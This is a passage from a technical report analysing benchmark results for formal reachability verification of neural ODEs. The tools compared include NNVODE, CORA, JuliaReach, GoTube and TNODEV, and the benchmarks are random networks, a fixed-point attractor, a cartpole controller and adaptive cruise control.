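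The slower methods produced only slightly tighter sets. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets on both models they finished, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had to enlarge part of the plot to make the difference visible. At the end of the 1-second run, the sets are a few hundredths of a unit across, while the enlarged views that show the four outlines separately cover only 0.0001 to 0.0002 units. The outlines in those views therefore differ by less than about 1% of the set's width. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes took 19 times as long as fixed zonotopes on the first model and 24 times as long on the second.

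Because of these results, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used fixed-step zonotopes for nonlinear blocks in all their later experiments. Adaptive methods don't require the user to know how to choose the settings. A user of the fixed method may have to try several step sizes, but on the three-dimensional oscillator, 28 fixed runs can finish in the time one adaptive zonotope run takes.

The oscillator is an easy case for ordinary zonotopes, however. Linearisation error grows with the square of the set's width, so it is tiny for a set this small. A wider set might bend enough over a longer run for a polynomial zonotope to fit it much better. The test shows that ordinary zonotopes are a sensible choice for small input sets and short runs, but not how much tightness they lose with wider sets or longer runs.

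### Why extra coordinates take so much time

Increasing the state from two variables to four multiplied the runtime of fixed zonotopes by 13. With a fixed step size, the number of time steps doesn't depend on the dimension, so most of the increase must come from the work within each step.

Much of that work is bounding derivatives. With n state variables, the right-hand side g has n components, each with n(n + 1)/2 distinct second derivatives. When CORA uses second derivatives to bound the linearisation error, it must compute a range for each of them over the current set, and recompute these ranges whenever the assumed error is too small.

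A polynomial zonotope keeps the second-order terms, so the tool has to bound third derivatives instead, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 of them for each component of g. The second-order terms also multiply generators together, and p generators form p(p + 1)/2 pairs, counting each generator paired with itself. The generator counts in this table assume the NNV tutorial's limit of 20 per state variable.

| State variables | Second derivatives | Third derivatives | Generators | Pairs of generators |
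|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 40 | 820 |
| 3 | 18 | 30 | 60 | 1,830 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 3,240 |
| 5 | 75 | 175 | 100 | 5,050 |

For ordinary zonotopes, processing the generators probably takes little time, since multiplying 80 generators by a 4 × 4 matrix takes only 1,280 multiplications. Evaluating the derivatives takes far more work because each one depends on the whole network. If the oscillator's hidden neurons use tanh, each second derivative combines contributions from 20 × 20 pairs of neurons, and CORA has to evaluate them with intervals instead of single numbers.

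The number of second derivatives rises by a factor of 6.7 between two and four variables, which is about half of the measured increase. Each formula also gets longer, because every neuron in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the state variables. The error bound may also be looser, because it sums n² products of widths for each coordinate (4 in two dimensions, 16 in four), so CORA may have to revise its guess more often.

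Polynomial zonotopes require extra computation to multiply generators, and they became slower relative to ordinary zonotopes as the dimension grew. With fixed settings, they took 6 times as long as ordinary zonotopes on the first oscillator and 11 times as long on the second.

With adaptive settings, a larger state can also change the number of steps. If it loosens the error bound, the method may need shorter steps to stay accurate, and it spends time choosing them. This would explain why the first extra coordinate multiplied the runtime by 7.3 for zonotopes with adaptive settings and by 4.3 with fixed settings. Polynomial zonotopes show the opposite pattern, with a factor of 5.3 for adaptive settings and 7.8 for fixed ones. Tighter sets might have allowed longer steps there, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't report the number of steps in any run.

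They suggest two ways to reduce the computation. The first is a better hybridisation technique, which would reduce the error of each linear approximation by having it cover a smaller region. The second is Koopman linearisation, which replaces the nonlinear equation with a linear one in new variables that are functions of the original state. Linear equations are much faster to analyze, as in the linear spiral example. The new equation is usually only an approximation, so a sound tool would also have to bound its error.

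### Six random networks

Each random network alternates three discrete layers with two nonlinear ODE blocks, and every layer uses tanh. The first block has one hidden layer, while the second computes its rate of change with a single tanh layer. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran each network with three input radii, using fixed-step zonotopes for the blocks and approximate star sets for the discrete layers. The last three columns give the runtimes in seconds.

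| Network | Inputs (and outputs) | State variables | Hidden neurons in first block | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| S | 2 | 3 | 5 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| M | 2 | 4 | 8 | 59.3 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
| L | 3 | 4 | 8 | 61.8 | 41.0 | 72.9 |
| XL | 3 | 5 | 10 | 168.3 | 262.4 | 1,226.3 |
| XXL | 4 | 5 | 10 | 223.9 | 115.4 | 243.6 |

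Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude that larger models generally take longer, except for XS at the smallest radius and XL at the largest. They attribute most of the increase in time to the number of state variables and find that the number of inputs and outputs matters much less.

The 57 seconds for XS is almost certainly start-up time, since it was the first run and the same network took about 3 seconds with larger input sets. Five of the six networks took longer at radius 0.01 than at 0.02, much as NNVODE was slowest on the smallest input sets for the spirals. The extra time could come from working out the derivative formulas for a new network, which the tool can reuse in later runs. The columns for the two larger radii are therefore a better guide to how long the analysis itself takes.

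M and L have ODE blocks of the same size, but L has one more input and one more output, so comparing them directly tests the effect of inputs and outputs. Their runtimes are within about 4% of each other at both smaller radii, but at a radius of 0.04, L took nearly twice as long. S and M have the same number of inputs and outputs but different ODE blocks, and M took about 3.7 times as long as S at every radius.

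This supports the conclusion about inputs and outputs better than the one about state variables. M has one more state variable than S, but its first block also has eight hidden neurons instead of five, and more neurons make every derivative slower to evaluate. The oscillators are stronger evidence about state variables because their hidden layers stay the same size. The number of neurons matters too. XS and the smallest oscillator both have two state variables, but XS took 3 seconds and the oscillator took 34. Differences in step size or integration time could also contribute to that gap.

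XL and XXL show how much the weights can affect running time. Although their blocks are the same size and XXL has more inputs and outputs, XL took more than twice as long as XXL at radius 0.02 and five times as long at 0.04. With only one random network of each size, there is no way to tell how typical either is.

XL's runtime rose with each increase in radius, from 168 to 262 and then to 1,226 seconds, so the last figure doesn't look like a one-off delay. L and XXL also slowed down between the two larger radii, by factors of 1.8 and 2.1, while the three smallest networks became slightly faster. On the spirals, the size of the input set had almost no effect on runtime.

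One possible reason is that the larger networks' sets grow wide enough to make the linearisation difficult. CORA may then have to revise its error bound several times or split the set. Having two blocks makes this worse because the first block's over-approximation carries into the second. If XL's random weights stretch the set more than XXL's do, XL could easily take longer even though it is smaller.

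## The fixed-point attractor

The fixed-point attractor is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, whose neurons feed back into one another and whose states change continuously. The model dates back to Beer's 1995 paper *On the dynamics of small continuous-time recurrent neural networks*, and Musau and Johnson proposed it as a verification benchmark in 2018. Its trajectories settle to a resting point, which makes it a simple test case for systems that must not diverge. It has five state variables, as many as the largest random networks, but NNVODE analysed it in seconds rather than minutes.

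### Which states drive the others

The equation is

ẋ = τx + W tanh(x), with τ = −0.000001

where tanh applies to each coordinate separately. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, give the 5 × 5 matrix W in blocks. Its first two columns are zero. The other three contain a 2 × 3 matrix A in the top two rows and the product BA in the bottom three, where B is a 3 × 2 matrix. Multiplying out gives these weights:

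| Rate of change | Weight on tanh(x₃) | Weight on tanh(x₄) | Weight on tanh(x₅) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ẋ₁ | −1.203 | −0.072 | −0.936 |
| ẋ₂ | 1.188 | −1.500 | 0.935 |
| ẋ₃ | −1.586 | 0.070 | −1.236 |
| ẋ₄ | 0.086 | −0.299 | 0.069 |
| ẋ₅ | 1.790 | −0.085 | 1.394 |

So x₃, x₄ and x₅ drive all five states, while x₁ and x₂ each affect only their own rate of change, through the tiny term τx.

The blocks also show that the motion is nearly two-dimensional. The bottom three rates are B times the top two, apart from the τ terms, so the vector

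q = (x₃, x₄, x₅) − B(x₁, x₂)

obeys q̇ = τq. Over 10 seconds q changes by about 0.001%. Three of the five dimensions are effectively frozen, and starting points with different values of q come to rest in different places. Only over something like a million seconds would they all drift to the origin.

According to NNV's tutorial on this system, the initial set should shrink as it converges. The tutorial describes the equation with −x in place of τx, a pull a million times stronger, which would shrink the set. With the benchmark's τ, the set flattens instead. For the input set that Sayed and colleagues used in 2026, linearising the flow along the central trajectory gives a volume that falls to about 7% of its initial value in 2 seconds, while the range of x₂ grows 3.6-fold.

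### The 2022 runtimes

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran the four tools over three horizons, all with an input radius of 0.01. The runtimes are in seconds.

| Horizon | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Timed out | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 s | Timed out | 42.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 s | Timed out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |

JuliaReach was the fastest tool here only at 2.5 seconds, although their text calls it "the fastest tool across the board". NNVODE was faster on the other two runs, and almost four times as fast on the longest.

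That last result is odd. Extending the horizon from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds added 5.3 seconds to NNVODE's runtime, but extending it from 2.5 to 10 seconds added only 0.9. With a fixed time step, runtime should grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, as GoTube's did, by 13 to 14 seconds for each extra second simulated. A longer time step in the 10-second run would explain the difference, but the paper's appendix lists settings only for the other three tools, so it's hard to tell whether NNVODE was really faster at 10 seconds or did a coarser analysis.

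Flow*'s failure is also surprising, because the written-out equations contain only 15 tanh terms. On the shortest run, using polynomials of order 8 and steps of 0.01, it could not finish 50 steps in two hours.

### Boxes against zonotopes and star sets

On the fixed-point attractor, the doubled system from mixed monotonicity usually gave a smaller box than NNV 2.0's set, although on the tanh spiral its box had about 14 times the area of NNV 2.0's set. In 2025, Sayed and colleagues reported these tightness scores for a 2-second run, with one score for each of three projections onto a plane and lower scores meaning tighter sets.

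| Method | x₁–x₂ | x₃–x₄ | x₄–x₅ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 13.22 |
| CORA, boundary only | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 109.1 |
| NNV 2.0 | 2.52 | 8.74 | 2.43 | 11.98 |
| Doubled system, single step | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 0.83 |
| Doubled system, incremental | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 25.41 |
| Doubled system, boundary only | 2.29 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 7.06 |
| Sampled-data, single step | 33.57 | 40.67 | 8.05 | 1.34 |
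| Sampled-data, incremental | 18.92 | 43.64 | 5.50 | 48.06 |
| Sampled-data, boundary only | 33.57 | 40.67 | 8.05 | 12.76 |

The slides report that the single-step doubled system is 131 times faster than CORA. That figure matches the comparison with CORA's boundary-only run. The system is only 16 times faster than the ordinary CORA run, according to the table.

The three versions of the doubled system produced identical scores because of the structure of W. The slope of tanh is always positive, so each entry of the Jacobian has the same sign as the corresponding weight. The method therefore needs no shifts, and dividing the run into shorter steps doesn't tighten the bounds. Boundary-only analysis doesn't help either. On a face where x₁ is fixed, x₃, x₄ and x₅ still vary over their full ranges, so the bounds on x₂ to x₅ are the same as for the whole input set. The faces where x₂ is fixed give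 the full range of x₁ in the same way. On the spiral, where each state affects the other, following only the boundary halved the area.

The 2026 comparison by Sayed and colleagues used the geometric mean width, which in five dimensions is the fifth root of the volume.

| Tool | Mean width | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| NNV 2.0 | 0.040 | 2.16 |
| CORA | 0.022 | 12.34 |

The fifth root makes these differences look small. NNV 2.0's figure corresponds to about 4 times the volume of TNODEV's box, which has nearly 5 times the volume of CORA's zonotope. As on the spiral, NNV 2.0's figure is for a box around the star set, so the star set itself may not be larger than TNODEV's box.

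NNV 2.0 calls CORA for this model, so its much looser result is surprising. The NNV 2.0 set may cover the whole last time step instead of only its end point. By the end of the run, x₃ has a true range of only about 0.003 but is still moving at about 0.2 per second, so covering a step of 0.05 seconds would widen its range to about 0.013. This would fit the 2025 scores, where NNV 2.0 did worst by far in the x₃–x₄ plane. The sets were much wider on the spiral, so the extra motion would add relatively little to their width.

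### Why the boxes stay small

Sayed and colleagues attribute TNODEV's good result to a reachable set that is closer to an upright box than the spiral's. The shape is only part of the reason, because the doubled system's bounds can loosen on the way to such a set, as they did on the spiral after a quarter turn.

The calculation below is for their 2026 input set, which extends 0.01 either side of (0, −0.586, 0.8, 0.523, 0.7). It uses a first-order approximation along the central trajectory and stops at 2 seconds, when that trajectory is near the middle of their safe set.

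| State | Starting width | Smallest possible box | Doubled system's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| x₂ | 0.02 | 0.072 | 0.093 |
| x₃ | 0.02 | 0.0028 | 0.0055 |
| x₄ | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| x₅ | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.069 |
| Geometric mean | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

The last entry matches TNODEV's published 0.030. The box is at most twice as wide as necessary in any coordinate, and usually much tighter.

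The network contains the kind of loop that ruined the boxes on the spiral. A rise in x₃ pushes x₅ up, and a rise in x₅ pushes x₃ down, so in the doubled system the width of each increases the width of the other. But x₅ climbs from 0.7 to about 2.4 during the run. The slope of tanh falls from 0.63 to 0.03 over that range, so x₅ nearly stops influencing the other states. The width of x₃ still adds to that of x₅, but x₅ adds hardly any width to x₃. The strong negative weight of x₃ on itself also shrinks its width.

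The good result therefore depends on the starting set as well as the network. For a small set around the origin, all the slopes stay close to 1 and the loop stays active. The doubled system's widths would soon be growing about sevenfold every second, although the real trajectories there converge. Boxes would probably have performed as badly on that set as they did on the spiral.

The sampled-data method did badly even on the favourable set. It needs bounds on how the final state depends on the initial state, and the slopes of tanh vary a lot during the run. Interval arithmetic has to cover every combination of those slopes, including many that don't occur on any trajectory.

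### The area ratio of 0.99

CORA's boundary-only score in the x₃–x₄ plane is 0.99. If the score were the computed area divided by the true area, a value below 1 would mean the computed set missed some reachable states and was therefore unsound.

Sayed and colleagues don't define the denominator on their poster or slides, where the plots show sampled end points in place of the true set. Using the area of those points' convex hull as the denominator would not explain the score, because the points are all reachable and, for a set this small and nearly convex, their hull should fit inside any sound enclosure. A hole left by boundary-only analysis would not explain it either. Such holes can occur in two dimensions, but when a five-dimensional set is projected onto a plane, the projection of its boundary covers that of its interior.

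It is possible to check the CORA result without knowing the denominator, because dividing one score by another cancels it. The scores of 0.99 and 2.30 put the area of CORA's set at 43% of the area of the doubled system's box. In the first-order calculation above, the true set's area in this plane is about 34% of that box's. CORA's set would then be about a quarter larger than the true one, so the score gives no reason to think that CORA missed anything. (This assumes that the 2025 test used the same input set as the 2026 one, which fits the end points in the plots.)

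The denominator must then be about a quarter too large. An axis-aligned box around the sampled points would be about that size, since the smallest such box around the whole true set has 39% more area than the set, and random samples rarely reach the corners. With that denominator, a sound method could score 0.99, but the score does not measure how much the computed set exceeds the true one. The other scores in that column probably make every method look tighter than it was.

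### Proving a safety property

In 2026 Sayed and colleagues also tested TNODEV on a safety property whose safe set was a box with sides between 0.03 and 0.11. In the first-order calculation, the doubled system's box for the whole input set extends past the safe set by only a few thousandths, at the lower end of x₁. TNODEV proved the property with all three splitting rules.

| Splitting rule | Cells proved safe | Iterations | Time (s) |
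|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9 | 17 | 53.78 |
| MSIR | 5 | 9 | 34.50 |
| ING | 2 | 3 | 53.78 |

All five sides of the input set have the same width, so the naive rule may cut x₁ or x₂. Cutting either is nearly useless because no other state depends on them. If x₁ is cut in half, the lower half has the same lower bound at the end of the run as the whole set did. MSIR avoids these cuts because the Jacobian columns for x₁ and x₂ contain only τ, which makes their scores roughly a million times smaller than the others.

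ING needed only one cut, but it runs the reachability analysis five extra times to choose a cut. Its time matches the naive rule's to the hundredth of a second, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Each iteration of the naive and MSIR runs took more than 3 seconds, about ten times the 0.32 seconds reported for a single reachability run. The 0.32 seconds may exclude computing the CORA flowpipe, as on the spiral.

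### Replacing the ODE with a residual network

Sayed and colleagues also used this network to test their indirect method, which transfers a proof between a neural ODE ẋ = f(x) and the one-block residual network (ResNet) u + f(u). The ResNet's single Euler step follows the initial rate of change in a straight line, while the neural ODE's trajectory curves, so the safety margin has to cover the gap between their end points.

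Taylor's theorem gives the gap. Expanding the trajectory from time 0 to time 1 gives

x(1) = u + f(u) + ½ẍ(t*)

for some unknown time t* between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, ẍ = f′(x)f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian of f. The gap is therefore

ε(u) = x(1) − (u + f(u)) = ½ f′(x(t*)) f(x(t*))

Because t* is unknown, the method computes a flowpipe for the whole second and then a set E that contains ½ f′(x)f(x) for every x in the flowpipe. This gives two inclusions:

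ODE outputs ⊆ ResNet output set ⊕ E

ResNet outputs ⊆ ODE output set ⊕ (−E)

Here ⊕ means adding every point of one set to every point of the other. If the enlarged set on the right fits inside the safe set, the model on the left is safe.

The derivation has a small gap. The paper uses one t* for the whole vector, but in several dimensions each coordinate may need a different one. The exact remainder is the integral of (1 − s)ẍ(s) from 0 to 1, which is a weighted average of the values of ½ẍ, so it must lie in E if E is convex. In the experiment E is a box, which is convex, so the result holds.

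The earlier example ż = −z, with inputs from 1 to 1.1, shows how loose the bound can be. The ResNet computes u − u = 0 for every input. The flowpipe covers 0.368 to 1.1, and f′(z)f(z) equals z, so E is [0.184, 0.55]. Adding E to 0 gives an interval that encloses the ODE's outputs, which run from 0.368 to 0.405, but is about ten times as wide as their range.

For the fixed-point attractor, Sayed and colleagues used a different input set from the TNODEV test, with x₁ from about 0.45 to 0.55 and x₂ from about 0.72 to 0.88. The safe set required x₁ to end between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.85. They used CORA to compute the flowpipe in 20 pieces, bounded the error over each piece and enclosed all the results in a box. No coordinate of the error exceeded 0.064 in absolute value. With this margin, they proved the ODE safe using the ResNet's output set, and the ResNet safe using the ODE's.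 The first proof needed the margin because some simulated ODE outputs fell outside the ResNet's set.

They compared their bound with one that Sander, Ablin and Peyré published in 2022. For this setting, the older bound is

(e^L − 1)/L × (largest absolute value of any coordinate of ½ f′(x)f(x))

where L is a Lipschitz constant of f. Here L is 3.62, so the factor is about 10 and the bound comes to 0.64 in every coordinate. The corresponding cube has about 16 million times the volume of E. It could not have proved either model safe, because a margin of 0.64 on both sides is 1.28 wide and the safe set is only 0.4 wide in x₁.

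The new margin is small partly because the states in this experiment start slowly. From the centre of the input set in the TNODEV test, x₃ starts much faster and then slows sharply. One Euler step takes it to about −0.97, while the real trajectory is at about −0.38 after 1 second. Any valid margin for that input set must be at least 0.59 in x₃, nine times the largest value in the ResNet experiment.

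The method may also save little work, because computing E requires a flowpipe for the neural ODE, and the end of that flowpipe already encloses the ODE's outputs. A user who wants to verify the ODE could check that set directly. Checking the ResNet directly is also easy, since it is only one pass through a small network. The bound is more useful to someone who has already analyzed one model and wants to reuse that analysis for the other, since the same E works for any safety property on the same inputs.

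## Cartpole with a recurrent controller

The cartpole benchmark has 12 state variables, more than twice as many as the fixed-point attractor. A cart with a pole hinged on top slides along a frictionless track, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Four of the states describe the cart and pole, and the other eight belong to the controller, which is a small continuous-time recurrent network.

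### The equations

Write x and v for the cart's position and velocity, θ for the pole's angle from vertical and ω for its angular velocity. Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, introduced the benchmark with these equations for the physics:

ẋ = v, θ̇ = ω

ω̇ = [g sin θ − cos θ · (F + mℓω² sin θ)/(M + m)] / [ℓ(4/3 − m cos²θ/(M + m))]

v̇ = [F + mℓ(ω² sin θ − ω̇ cos θ)] / (M + m)

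The cart's mass M is 1 kg, the pole's mass m is 0.1 kg, half the pole's length ℓ is 0.5 m, and g is 9.81 m/s². F is the force on the cart in newtons, which the controller computes from its eight hidden states h and the physical states p = (x, v, θ, ω):

ḣ = −h + tanh(Rh + Wp + b)

F = 10 tanh(Uh + c)

Training sets the weights R, W and U and the biases b and c. The term −h pulls each hidden state back towards zero, and the outer tanh keeps the force below 10 N in either direction.

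A neural network defines only the controller's equations. The other equations describe the cartpole's mechanics and contain sines, cosines and a division. The system is therefore not a pure neural ODE, in which a network would define the whole right-hand side. Sayed and colleagues list it among their pure neural ODE benchmarks, although their appendix describes the mixture. The reachability tools can still handle the system because they treat it as one nonlinear differential equation. The controller runs continuously, so there are no control periods to unroll.

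Near upright, the pole's equation is roughly ω̇ = 15.8θ − 1.46F. With no force on the cart, a small tilt would grow about 27-fold in one second. The controller has to cancel that growth, and a reachability tool has to track the cancellation, or its sets will grow as if the pole were falling.

### How small the input set is

The pole starts at an angle of 0.001 radians with every other state at zero, and each state can vary by 0.0001 either way. The table shows these values in everyday units beside the safe set that Sayed and colleagues chose for their 2026 proof.

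| State | Input set | Safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | ±0.1 mm | ±15 mm |
| Cart velocity | ±0.1 mm/s | −110 to 60 mm/s |
| Pole angle | 0.052° to 0.063° | −0.86° to 1.15° |
| Pole angular velocity | ±0.006° per second | −2.9° to 9.2° per second |
| Each hidden state | ±0.0001 | ±0.2 |

The pole is 1 m long, so its tip starts about 1 mm off vertical, give or take 0.1 mm. A real cart's sensors and bearings would probably add more uncertainty than this. The standard CartPole training environment starts each episode with all four physical states anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, a range 500 times as wide as the benchmark's for each state. Covering that range would take 500⁴ (about 62 billion) boxes of the benchmark's size, even with the hidden states fixed. A proof for this input set therefore covers a tiny part of the situations the controller would meet.

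### Results before NNVODE

Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues built the benchmark to test LRT-NG, a deterministic tool that follows the centre of a ball of starting points and bounds how much the flow can stretch the ball. With time steps of 0.00001 seconds, LRT-NG enclosed the first second of motion. Flow* and CAPD, a library for rigorous numerical integration, had both failed by the 0.135-second mark. Gruenbacher and colleagues suggested exploring statistical methods for longer runs.

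*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) gives the theory for such a method. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method, once implemented, was too slow even for low-dimensional models, and introduces a tool of the same name to replace it. The paper compares GoTube, at a 95% confidence level, with the deterministic tools on the cartpole, measuring the average volume of each tube's cross-sections.

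| Tool | Average volume, 1 s | Radius of a ball with that volume | Average volume, 10 s | Radius of a ball with that volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoTube | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.0017 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.026 |
| LRT-NG | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.0061 | Failed | Failed |
| Flow*, CAPD and LRT (LRT-NG's predecessor) | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

LRT-NG's volume over one second was more than four million times GoTube's, but in 12 dimensions that corresponds to a tube only 3.6 times as wide. GoTube's bigger advantage was that it reached 10 seconds, which LRT-NG did not. The results were similar with a second controller, a liquid time-constant network, whose neurons respond at speeds that depend on their inputs. Both tools enclosed 0.35 seconds of that version, but only GoTube enclosed 10 seconds.

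### The 2022 comparison

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran four tools on the cartpole with an input radius of 0.0001. The runtimes are in seconds.

| Horizon | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Timed out | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| 1 s | Timed out | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| 2 s | Timed out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

JuliaReach was 21 to 29 times as fast as NNVODE and 57 to 115 times as fast as GoTube. Judging from the plots, it also produced the tightest sets, while GoTube's were the largest.

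GoTube took about 1,500 seconds for each second of motion, and its runtime grew almost in proportion to the horizon, as Gruenbacher and colleagues had also found. The hardware may explain much of the slowness. GoTube simulates many trajectories in parallel, and its developers ran it on a workstation with a GPU, whereas the specification of the desktop in the 2022 comparison lists only a CPU. On the workstation, GoTube finished the 10-second cartpole run within a one-hour limit, though it computed a ball every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.01.

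The size of GoTube's sets depends partly on its settings. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues let the tube be 1.5 times as wide as needed to contain the sampled trajectories, compared with 1.1 times in the GoTube paper. That makes the tube 36% wider and multiplies its volume by 41. The shape probably matters too, because a ball wide enough to cover a large spread in one hidden state is just as wide in cart position. GoTube's starting set was, if anything, easier, since its ball of radius 0.0001 fits inside the box that the other tools start from and has about a three-thousandth of the box's volume.

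### Why JuliaReach beat NNVODE

JuliaReach and Flow* both use Taylor models, but Flow* could not complete even 0.1 seconds, so Taylor models alone do not explain why JuliaReach did better than the zonotope-based tool. The shape of the sets does not explain it either, because with the low-order settings used here, JuliaReach's set at any moment was itself a zonotope. The two tools calculated their sets differently, but no published experiment isolates which part of the calculation made the difference. The explanation below is inferred from the settings and the equations.

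The input set is so small that the model behaves almost linearly across it. For a single tanh, a linear approximation over a radius of 0.0001 is off by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹. High-order terms in the initial state therefore add almost no accuracy, but they take a lot of computation. JuliaReach's polynomials had at most 78 terms per state variable. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues set Flow* to order 30 for the shortest run, which allows up to 37 billion terms per state variable, and to order 8 for the longest, which still allows about 200,000. Flow* can drop negligible terms, but it has to compute many of them first.

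NNVODE used CORA's fixed-step zonotopes, which require bounds on second derivatives. The 12-state system has 936 second derivatives, more than 700 of which are not identically zero. JuliaReach's method evaluates the right-hand side directly on short polynomials and does not need these bounds. This could explain most of the gap in runtime.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the computation time to the number of states, citing the cartpole and the damped oscillator. The two benchmarks don't fit that explanation very well, since NNVODE needed 404 seconds for one second of the 12-state cartpole and 441 seconds for one second of the four-state oscillator. The oscillator's network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, so each of its second derivatives is a long formula, while each hidden state of the cartpole depends on a single tanh. The step sizes may also have differed. Either way, the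 complexity of the right-hand side seems to matter about as much as the number of states.

The difference in tightness is harder to explain because the paper gives cartpole settings only for the other three tools. CORA may have had to merge generators early in the run, or NNVODE's plotted sets may cover a whole time step instead of an instant, as they may have on the fixed-point attractor. A state that changes by 0.1 per second moves 0.001 during a step of 0.01 seconds, which is five times the full width of the input set. That movement alone could make NNVODE's sets look much larger.

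### TNODEV's proof

Sayed and colleagues tested whether TNODEV could prove that every cartpole trajectory from the input set ends in the safe set given earlier. They tried each of TNODEV's three rules for splitting the input set. They did not measure the size of TNODEV's sets on this benchmark.

| Splitting rule | Cells proved safe | Iterations | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (widest side) | 1,019 | 2,037 | 2.73 min | SAFE |
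| MSIR (width times Jacobian) | 32 | 63 | 56.43 s | SAFE |
| ING (gradient) | 0 | 5,000 | 54.03 min | UNKNOWN |

The paper does not state the horizon for this test, so the proof can't be compared with the 2022 runs of 0.1, 1 and 2 seconds. Without the horizon, it is also hard to tell how demanding the property is. According to the equations, a pole that starts in the input set and receives no force would stay within the safe set's limits on the cart and pole for about 0.9 seconds. If the horizon was shorter than that, a controller that applied no force would also have met those limits, though not necessarily the limits on the hidden states. The property covers only the final state, so it does not rule out a larger swing earlier in the run.

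The iteration counts show how much the choice of side matters in 12 dimensions. All the sides start out equal, so the naive rule cuts all 12 sides of a cell once before it cuts any of them twice. Its 1,019 cells are just short of the 1,024 that ten rounds of halving would produce, which suggests that most cells had been halved along ten different sides. MSIR's 32 cells correspond to five rounds. MSIR can skip sides that have little effect and return to the ones that matter, perhaps including the pole's angle, which has an entry of about 15.8 in the Jacobian.

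MSIR used 32 times fewer iterations than the naive rule but was only 2.9 times as fast. A start-up time of about 50 seconds in both runs would explain this. Idle processors would also explain it, since the test machine could run 32 threads at once and MSIR had few cells to share among them.

Sayed and colleagues attribute ING's failure to the 12 extra reachability runs it needs for each cut and to possibly poor choices of which side to cut. The extra runs help explain why it took 54 minutes, but not why it failed, because ING ran out of iterations with more than an hour of its two-hour time limit left. The poor choices must therefore be the main cause. If TNODEV worked through its queue in order, 5,000 iterations were enough to halve every cell about 12 times, more than the naive rule needed, and still no cell passed. ING's scores may have been mostly numerical noise, as on the linear spiral,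 because the cartpole is nearly linear over an input set this small.

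## Adaptive cruise control with learned car dynamics

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a speed set by the driver and slows it down when the car ahead gets too close. In this benchmark, a neural ODE describes how the two cars move, and a separate neural network controls the car behind. The controller acts at fixed intervals, unlike the cartpole's controller, which was part of the differential equation. A tool therefore has to alternate between the discrete controller and the continuous neural ODE.

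### The cars and the safety rule

The controller has five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the set speed (30 m/s, or 108 km/h), the desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. It outputs an acceleration command, which stays constant until the next reading.

At the start, the lead car suddenly brakes with a command of −2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control periods, the gap must satisfy

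x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego

where x is position in metres, v is speed in metres per second and "ego" is the following car. At 30 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 52 m.

The original benchmark describes each car with three equations:

ẋ = v, v̇ = γ, γ̇ = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v²

Here γ is the car's actual acceleration, a is the commanded acceleration, and the last term is air drag. The actual acceleration takes about half a second to catch up with a new command.

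| State | Range in the original benchmark | Range in the 2026 TNODEV test |
|---|---|---|
| Lead position | 90 to 110 m | 90 to 110 m |
| Lead speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s | 31 to 33 m/s |
| Ego position | 10 to 11 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Ego speed | 30 to 30.2 m/s | 29 to 31 m/s |

The rule is fairly easy to satisfy. According to the original equations, the lead car slows by about 9 m/s in 5 seconds. If the ego car held its speed, in the worst case the gap would still exceed the required distance by about 15 m for the original ranges and nearly 5 m for the wider ones. The proof therefore mostly shows that the controller doesn't speed up when it shouldn't.

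### Learning the car model

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues replaced the original equations with neural ODEs trained on simulation data. They kept ẋ = v and v̇ = γ for both cars, since these hold by definition, and used a network only to learn how the accelerations change. The models are third-order because the network computes the third derivative of position.

The network takes four inputs, the actual and commanded accelerations of both cars, and outputs the rate of change of each. With the cars' positions and speeds, the system has eight state variables. The commands stay constant between readings, so their rates should be zero, but the network has to learn this from data. It doesn't receive the speeds, so it can't reproduce the drag term exactly. Drag contributes only about 0.1 m/s³ at these speeds, and a constant bias can account for most of it.

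The learned car dynamics have two versions, one linear and one with tanh activations. The original equations are linear apart from drag, so the linear version can match them almost exactly, while the tanh version has to approximate nearly linear equations with nonlinear functions.

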